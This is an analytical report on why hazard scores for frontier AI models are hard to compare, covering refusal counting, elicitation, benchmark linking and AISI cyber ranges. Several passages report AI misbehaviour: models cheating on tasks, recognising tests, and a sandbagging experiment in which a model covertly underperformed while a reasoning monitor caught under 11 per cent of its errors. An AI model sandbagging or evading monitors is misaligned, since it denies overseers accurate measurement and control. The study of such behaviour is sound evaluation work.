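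Tests differ more when only some give partial credit. ExploitBench checks 16 steps towards a full attack and combines the steps a model achieves over five attempts. ExploitGym gives no credit for partial progress and requires a judge to confirm that the attack used the intended flaw. OpenAI believes Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench may be inflated because the model had learned about old flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled and used a different one. ExploitGym would have counted this as a failure. For the software's owner it was still a break-in, but a remembered flaw is of little use against software that has since been repaired.

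OpenAI changed the ExploitBench scoring rule and its own test software between the cards for GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, and said the changes had raised scores slightly. The ExploitBench scores on the two cards are therefore not fully comparable, even though they come from the same developer.

Refusals can matter more than any of this. If a model answers $c$ of $n$ questions correctly and refuses $r$, there are three reasonable scores:

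$$\frac{c}{n} \qquad \frac{c}{n-r} \qquad \frac{c+r}{n}$$

The first rule counts refusals as failures, the second leaves them out and the third counts them as successes. On OpenAI's tacit-knowledge test, Astra's reported scores correspond to 38 right answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers. That is 63 per cent under the first rule, 86 under the second and 90 under the third. The pass mark is 80, so Astra would fail only under the first. OpenAI uses the third rule for its biology tests, while SecureBio uses the second.

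A model that refuses a question may still know the answer, like a pupil who leaves one blank. Counting refusals as failures is right for measuring what the public can get out of the released model, but not for measuring what the model could do if someone got round its safeguards. For the Critical level in biology, OpenAI avoids this problem by also testing a "helpful-only" version that it has not trained to refuse.

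A hazard score is ambiguous unless the developer states which form of the model it tested, because safeguards can completely change how often a model refuses. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compared variants of one model with different safeguards. An early variant, which lacked the separate filters that screen requests, rarely refused tasks in one sensitive benchmark. After SecureBio told OpenAI, the company supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. According to TecAdmin, Anthropic sells the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2 and as Claude Mythos 5.2, which has fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is available only to approved organisations.

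Testers can also differ in how they score cheating. On a test in which the model has to train another model, OpenAI gives zero to any run that an AI judge classifies as cheating. Another tester could discard those runs or count them as successes.

How testers count runs in which a model cheats can affect its *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In an invented example, a model does 100 runs on tasks of a certain length, succeeding honestly in 40, cheating in 30 and failing in 30. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 57 per cent if the tester discards those runs, and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. If the success rate falls by 10 percentage points each time task length doubles, the 30-point gap between the lowest and highest rates equals three doublings. Counting cheating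 as success therefore makes the time horizon eight times as long as counting it as failure.

### Stakes that push scores down

High stakes pushed school test scores up, but an AI developer may prefer a low hazard score because a high one brings extra cost and delay. After OpenAI decided that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, it tightened its security and monitoring and paused internal work that did not comply. A developer whose model scored just below the threshold could avoid much of this.

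The main worry is therefore weak *elicitation*, meaning too little effort to draw out a model's best performance. Without falsifying anything, a developer can allow one attempt instead of five, use a simple harness, stop after an hour or count refusals as failures, and each choice is defensible on its own. It can also choose the test, and could pick the one on which its model looks weakest, much as California feared that school districts would choose whichever test flattered them. The developer can set the pass mark too. OpenAI called its pass marks for the new biology tests at the Critical level preliminary and said they were difficult to set. It based them on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and Astra fell short of all of them.

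Several results suggest that ordinary testing misses some of what models can do. OpenAI calls its own results a lower bound and says that more prompting, further training or longer runs could bring out more. It later trained a version of Astra for security work, GPT-6 Cyber, which scored 48.5 per cent on ExploitGym, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). Astra had scored 42.4 per cent. Some of the gain may be new skill rather than skill the first test missed, but someone else with the means to train the model could have obtained it too. AISI also described its Zero Energy results as a minimum and thought the models could probably do more, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

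Outside testers have less reason to want a low score, but they often have little time. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and delivered its first findings four days later. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to test the earlier Astra.

None of this shows that a developer has held back on purpose, and some evidence suggests otherwise. OpenAI chose the rule for refusals that makes its models look most dangerous. It declared Astra Critical in cybersecurity, and two months later said that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High in AI self-improvement. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi, who often criticizes the company, gave it credit "for admitting this rather than dodging".

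Developers also have their own reasons to look hard for dangers. They have to protect their systems from their models, and an outside tester may find and publicize a danger they missed. In cybersecurity, a high score even helps sell the product, because defenders and attackers use the same skill to find flaws. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber with its benchmark scores and a list of flaws it had found, and offered it to approved security customers.

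This reply is much stronger for cybersecurity than for biology. Few customers would buy a model because it does well on a test of help with pathogens, so developers have a weaker commercial reason to report a high score. Incentives may therefore bias the cybersecurity and biology scores in a hazard suite in opposite directions. The incentives may also differ between developers, depending on which ones sell security products and how heavily each company's threshold burdens it. This leaves the direction of bias in hazard scores uncertain, whereas school test scores were known to be inflated, and researchers could estimate the average inflation by comparing state tests with NAEP.

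### Models that recognise a test

Pupils know when they are being tested, and AI models sometimes do too, which may change how the models behave. Apollo Research found that in 41 per cent of samples at a high reasoning setting, Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated, compared with 28 per cent for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's figure was 51 per cent. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model either way. Zvi quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

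Counting the times a model says it is being tested probably underestimates how often it recognizes a test. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi quotes Anthropic's finding that the model could often tell tests from real use even when its reasoning did not mention the distinction.

These findings come mostly from tests of whether a model behaves well. A test of skill is harder to distort in this way, because a model cannot solve a problem beyond its ability just by recognising the test. But it could deliberately do worse than it is able to, which researchers call *sandbagging*. To test whether Astra could do this unnoticed, OpenAI told it to underperform on 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects, and its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the deliberate errors, compared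 with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

A 16-point drop on the tacit-knowledge test would have taken Astra's score from 90 per cent to 74, below the pass mark of 80. But OpenAI had told Astra to underperform, so the experiment does not show that it does so unprompted. Zvi noted that GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on the biology tests for the High level, and said he was worried about sandbagging. More refusals, a different test setup or chance could equally explain a small decline.

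The closest precedent in the school literature for a model not trying on a test is the link between NAEP and the entrance test for the US armed forces. The applicants probably did not try hard, but this was apparent only from the entrance test's national norms. Hazard suites have expert baselines, but these measure how well people do, so they can't be used to tell how well the model would have done if it had tried.

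Recognizing a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In AISI's simulated security exercises, Astra often reasoned that the environment might not be real, and sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in the simulation. AISI noted that if Astra attacks outside targets only when it has correctly concluded that they are fake, the results are much weaker evidence about what it would do in the real world. AISI could not yet say how much this had influenced the model, and it pointed out that other companies' models had wrongly called parts of their surroundings simulated before taking harmful actions in real incidents. If recognition always lowered scores, testers could allow for it by adding a margin to every result, but where recognition had raised scores, the margin would increase the error. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.1, has a separate capability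 level for "stealth and situational awareness".

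## Common scales and common tests for AI models

To compare models from different AI developers, evaluators must either link the developers' hazard suites or give all the models the same test. The first committee examined linking for school tests, and the second preferred a common test. Researchers have tried both approaches with AI models.

### Epoch AI's common scale

The most ambitious link comes from Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) on one scale. Google DeepMind paid for the work, and two of its researchers took part. The average model had taken only seven of the tests. The method assumes that a model's score depends on three numbers:

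$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50 per cent. The slope sets how fast the score changes around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. A model's score rises from 20 to 80 per cent over about 13 points of capability on the benchmark with the steeper slope, and over about 35 points on the other. Educational testing has long applied this kind of formula to single questions, under the name item response theory.

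Only the scores are known at the start. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that reproduce them most closely, and the models that have taken several benchmarks hold the scale together. In an invented example, both slopes are 1:

| | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 88% | not taken |
| Model Y | not taken | 50% |
| Model Z | 73% | 27% |

The formula puts Z one unit above A's difficulty and one unit below B's, so B is two units harder than A. It puts X two units above A's difficulty and Y at B's difficulty, so X and Y are equally capable, although they have no test in common and their scores look very different.

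Z links the two tests, as the Virginia pupils who took both the old and the new mathematics test did. The comparison is only right if Z is typical. If Z's developer had trained it heavily on tasks like those in A, A would look too easy relative to B, and Y would seem more capable than it is. Ho and colleagues dropped every model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, which gives the remaining tests more overlap.

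### Checks on the scale

The first step in the committee's procedure is to identify the purpose of a link. Epoch's scale is meant to track general capability for longer than any single benchmark can, and there is fairly good evidence that it works for this purpose. Ho and colleagues used about 60 per cent of the models with known time horizons to fit a formula that predicts time horizon from capability, then tested it on the rest. Capability explained 85 per cent of the variation in time horizons, whereas single benchmarks typically explained 62 per cent.

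The scale is less accurate for any one test. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, it explained 71 per cent of the variation on average, so the typical error is $\sqrt{1-0.71} \approx 0.54$ standard deviations of the models' scores, close to the 0.59 for a Virginia pupil. This understates the error, because the scores being predicted were also used to build the scale.

Some of the errors also depend on the developer. Several Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. Ho and colleagues took this as weak evidence that the companies train for different things. In the committee's terms, the link changes from group to group, and here the groups are the developers whose models a reader wants to compare. A single number for capability cannot represent such differences. Ho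 and colleagues say that the assumption is false and that they made it to see how far the simplest method would go.

According to Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*, the index works because scores on different benchmarks are highly correlated. Part of that correlation probably arises because the models range from weak old ones to the best of 2025. Explaining 71 per cent of the variation corresponds to a correlation of .84. Among models whose capabilities spread only a third as widely, errors of the same size would reduce the correlation to about .46. So the scale can be trusted to place GPT-5 above GPT-4, but it is much less reliable for ordering two rival models released in the same month.

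Testing conditions also varied. Epoch ran some of the tests itself but took most results from outside sources, which often used different harnesses for different models. When a model had several results, Ho and colleagues kept the highest. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that developers may publish only flattering scores. To counter this, Epoch adds its own tests and independent leaderboards.

Hardly any of the 38 benchmarks concern hazards. Only Cybench tests hacking, and none tests whether a model can help with biological weapons. The FAQ says that a highly specialised model may get a low score even if it is very capable in its own field. That is reasonable for an index of general ability, but it makes the index a poor way to judge danger, because an attacker may need only one specialised skill.

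### A scale for cyber tests

Epoch AI has since built a cybersecurity version of its general index. According to its *Domain-specific ECI*, the general index had almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch added 34 and refitted the whole scale. *Domain-specific ECI* also describes versions for mathematics and software engineering, but none for biology.

The appendix to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) shows how differently the tests on a common scale can be scored. AISI scores its challenges by the average success rate of single attempts. Anthropic's test on smart contracts allows eight attempts, and OpenAI's cyber ranges, which simulate whole networks, allow 16. Epoch's method handles these differences fairly well as long as each test applies the same rule to every model, because a test that allows 16 attempts is assigned a lower difficulty. When OpenAI rebuilt one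 of its test set-ups, Epoch treated the old and new versions as separate benchmarks.

Suites that only one developer runs are a harder problem. OpenAI's ranges can be used to compare OpenAI's models with each other, but comparing them with Anthropic's also requires other tests that both companies' models have taken. One such test is CyScenarioBench, developed by the security firm Irregular. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have all reported results on it, and Irregular confirmed to Epoch that the figures are comparable between companies. Claude Mythos 5 scored 36.7 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16.6 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark both scored zero, but the test is hard, so those two models may still differ in ability.

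Epoch used the cyber scale to estimate that the version of Claude Mythos Preview released to Anthropic's partners in April 2026 was 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. It estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Mythos was probably further ahead, but the intervals overlap and the size of its lead over GPT-5.5 is very uncertain. Some of the public argument about the two models arose because an earlier version of Mythos Preview, with scores close to GPT-5.5's, had gone by the same name.

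The scale mostly measures how well models exploit known flaws. Epoch found no test with room for higher scores that measures how well models find new flaws in source code, and it drew a much weaker conclusion about that skill.

### Four safety tests that disagreed

In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) checked whether different safety tests rank models in the same order. They tested 12 models on four benchmarks, and 11 had results on all four. AgentHarm measures whether a model carries out harmful requests. AgentDojo and InjecAgent measure whether it obeys malicious instructions hidden in material it reads. ODCV-Bench measures whether it breaks rules to reach a target.

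To measure agreement they used Kendall's $W$. Each test ranks the models, and the ranks of each model are added up. If the tests agree, some models have very low totals and others very high ones. If they disagree, the totals are all similar. With $k$ tests, $n$ models and $S$ as the sum of the squared differences between the totals and their average,

$$W = \frac{12\,S}{k^2\,(n^3-n)}$$

$W$ is 1 when all the tests give the same order and 0 when all the totals are equal. For $k$ tests, random rankings give $1/k$ on average, or 0.25 for four tests. Li and colleagues found $W = 0.10$, with $p = 0.94$, so random rankings would show at least this much agreement 94 per cent of the time. Grok 4.20, for example, was the least safe of the 11 models on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo.

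With only 11 models, $W$ would have had to reach about 0.46 to be statistically significant, which corresponds to an average correlation of about .28 between the rankings. The study could easily have missed weak agreement, though it would hardly have missed agreement as strong as that between Virginia's two tests. InjecAgent, one of the four tests, also contributed almost nothing, because 10 of the 11 models scored zero on it. Recalculating $W$ from the study's rounded scores gives 0.15, or 0.19 with the usual correction for ties. Both are still below the average for random rankings.

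Li and colleagues call the results contradictory, which seems too strong, because the tests may measure things as different as reading and mathematics, and a child can be good at one and poor at the other. AgentDojo places the same kind of attack in five simulated workplaces, and the rankings from four of them agreed closely, with rank correlations of .76 to .92. The study is good evidence against treating "safety" as one quantity that any safety test will measure. It cannot show whether two tests of the same hazard would generally agree, because only AgentDojo and InjecAgent shared a hazard.

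The four tests also measure how models behave, whereas hazard suites are supposed to measure what models can do. But if a developer counts refusals as wrong answers, a hazard suite's scores also depend on behavior, and the high correlations between ordinary capability tests are no longer a reason to expect hazard suites to agree.

### Models as test takers

In some ways AI models are much easier to compare than pupils. A tester can give different tests to two identical copies of a model, and neither copy will be tired, as some of North Carolina's pupils were, or remember the other test. Anyone with access to a model can also give it the same test a hundred times and measure directly how much its score varies by chance, whereas the committee could only imagine a pupil taking the same test over and over.

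Running one model a hundred times is no substitute for testing many models, because it does not show whether another model would fit the same link. Virginia's correlation of .81 came from 596 pupils and has a 95 per cent confidence interval of .78 to .84. With 11 models, the same correlation would have an interval of .41 to .95. Models from one developer also share training methods and data, so the effective sample size is even smaller. Checking the link separately for each developer, as the committee would have required, may leave three or four models in a group.

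AI models and their tests also change faster than students and school tests do. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quoted a warning from Stanford's AI Index that tests "intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". Linking two tests requires models that score between the floor and the ceiling on both, and by the time enough of them exist, the best models may have reached the ceiling. Epoch handles this by refitting its scale as results arrive, much as the district scale used a new link for each year. As a result, a model's score can shift even when the model has not changed.

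Secrecy also makes hazard tests harder to link than school tests. Anyone with permission could give a school's students two commercial tests, but many hazard suites are secret because published tasks can end up in training data and some would help an attacker. An outsider can't run a rival's model on a secret suite, and two suites can't be linked without results from models that were run on both.

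### One examiner and one network

A common test avoids most of these difficulties. AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which a model has to take over in a 32-step attack, and uses it to test models from different developers. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that a new checkpoint (a saved version) of Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 runs, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Using the same test for different developers' models comes close to what the second committee recommended for schools.

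It is tempting to conclude that Mythos was twice as good. Suppose instead that the two models were equally good, and that nine of the 20 runs would have succeeded whichever model had made them. The chance that a random split gives Mythos six or more of the nine is

$$\frac{\binom{10}{6}\binom{10}{3}+\binom{10}{7}\binom{10}{2}+\binom{10}{8}\binom{10}{1}+\binom{10}{9}\binom{10}{0}}{\binom{20}{9}} = \frac{31{,}060}{167{,}960} \approx 0.185$$

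GPT-5.5 could just as easily have been ahead by the same margin, so the chance of a gap this large in either direction is about 0.37 (Fisher's exact test). Chance alone would produce such a gap more than a third of the time, so it is very weak evidence that one model is better.

Mythos also completed AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 runs, and Epoch AI notes that every other model had failed all ten. An exact test on both ranges together gives a $p$ of about 0.07. So Mythos was probably the stronger model, but the results on these two ranges alone don't establish it.

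Earlier results on The Last Ones show how much such counts can vary. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported 3 successes in 10 for the previous Mythos checkpoint and 2 in 10 for GPT-5.5. The improvement between Mythos checkpoints, from 3 to 6, is exactly as compatible with chance as the gap between the companies.

More runs would help. If the true success rates were 60 and 30 per cent, a tester would need 40 to 50 runs of each model to have a good chance of detecting the difference. That is probably affordable. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median cost per solution of $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, AISI's newer and harder range. Fifty runs at the higher price would cost about $21,000. The number of steps completed in each run also provides more information than success or failure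 alone, and AISI publishes average step counts.

Even many runs on one range would show only which model is better at that range under those conditions. The networks in AISI's two earlier ranges had no active defenders, and the models already had access when they began. AISI also limited each run to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and thought that results would keep improving beyond that, especially for recent models. The same limit can therefore hold one model back more than another. AISI sets a far lower limit of 2.5 million tokens on its narrower cyber tasks, because without it the best models succeed too often for the tasks to measure their time horizons.

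A shared test can also fail to separate the models that matter. On the Zero Energy range, both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The range therefore clearly separates the old model from the new ones, but it distinguishes the two new ones only by speed and cost. AISI had so far reported results on it only for OpenAI models, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that AISI planned to test other companies' models next. Using a single examiner also doesn't solve the problem of models recognising that they are being tested. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warns that this has become more common and that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result.

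### What developers would have to report

Most readers will have neither a good link nor a common test, and must judge from developers' documents whether two scores are comparable. The most detailed standard for such documents is STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues proposed in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025). It sets out 28 criteria in six categories for reporting chemical and biological tests so that outsiders can judge whether a test was rigorous, and it gives examples of good reporting. Outsiders can use it as a checklist, as *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) did for three developers' reports from spring 2025.

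Li and colleagues proposed a shorter list for tests of how AI agents behave. It includes the variation between runs, the rate of needless refusals and a check on any AI judge. They surveyed 45 tests and related tools, and 26 of these did not give even basic facts such as the number of tasks.

A rigorous test is not necessarily comparable with another rigorous test. The committees' criteria suggest what a reader would need in order to compare two developers:

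| What the developer reports | What a reader can then judge |
|---|---|
| Exact checkpoint, and which safeguards were active | Whether two scores concern the same form of a model |
| Harness, tools, and limits on time and tokens | Whether one model had better conditions |
| Attempts per task, and rules for partial credit and cheating | Whether a different rule explains the gap |
| Numbers of right, wrong and refused answers | The score under each way of counting refusals |
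| Results for every task and every run | The margin of error, and whether a few tasks cause the gap |
| Source of the pass mark, and number of experts behind it | Whether two pass marks are equally strict |
| Changes since the last report | Whether a trend is real |
| Scores on tests that other developers also use | How the two suites might be linked |

Results for each task would be especially useful. Ho and colleagues had to use overall scores because so few benchmarks have more detailed results available, so their method would give a test double weight if somebody split it in two. A developer can release task-level results under code numbers without revealing the tasks. If even that is too risky, a trusted outsider can check the results, and several developers already share unpublished details of their tests with government institutes.

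The last row of the table is the hardest to fill. Li and colleagues suggest that researchers agree on 8 to 10 representative benchmarks as a shared anchor. Another option is available because models, unlike students, can be copied exactly. Every developer could run its secret suite on the same few openly available models and publish their scores. These models would connect the suites as model Z does in the example above, and no developer would have to reveal a task or give a competitor a new model. If two developers also ran the same open model on the same public test, any difference in scores beyond chance would measure the effect of their harnesses.

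Open models are often weaker than the newest private ones, so they may all score near zero on the hardest suites, and their scores could not then be used to link those suites. They would be most informative on suites where they score in the middle of the range. If half a dozen open models ranked in clearly different orders on two such biology suites, with enough runs to rule out chance, no formula could convert scores on one suite into scores on the other.
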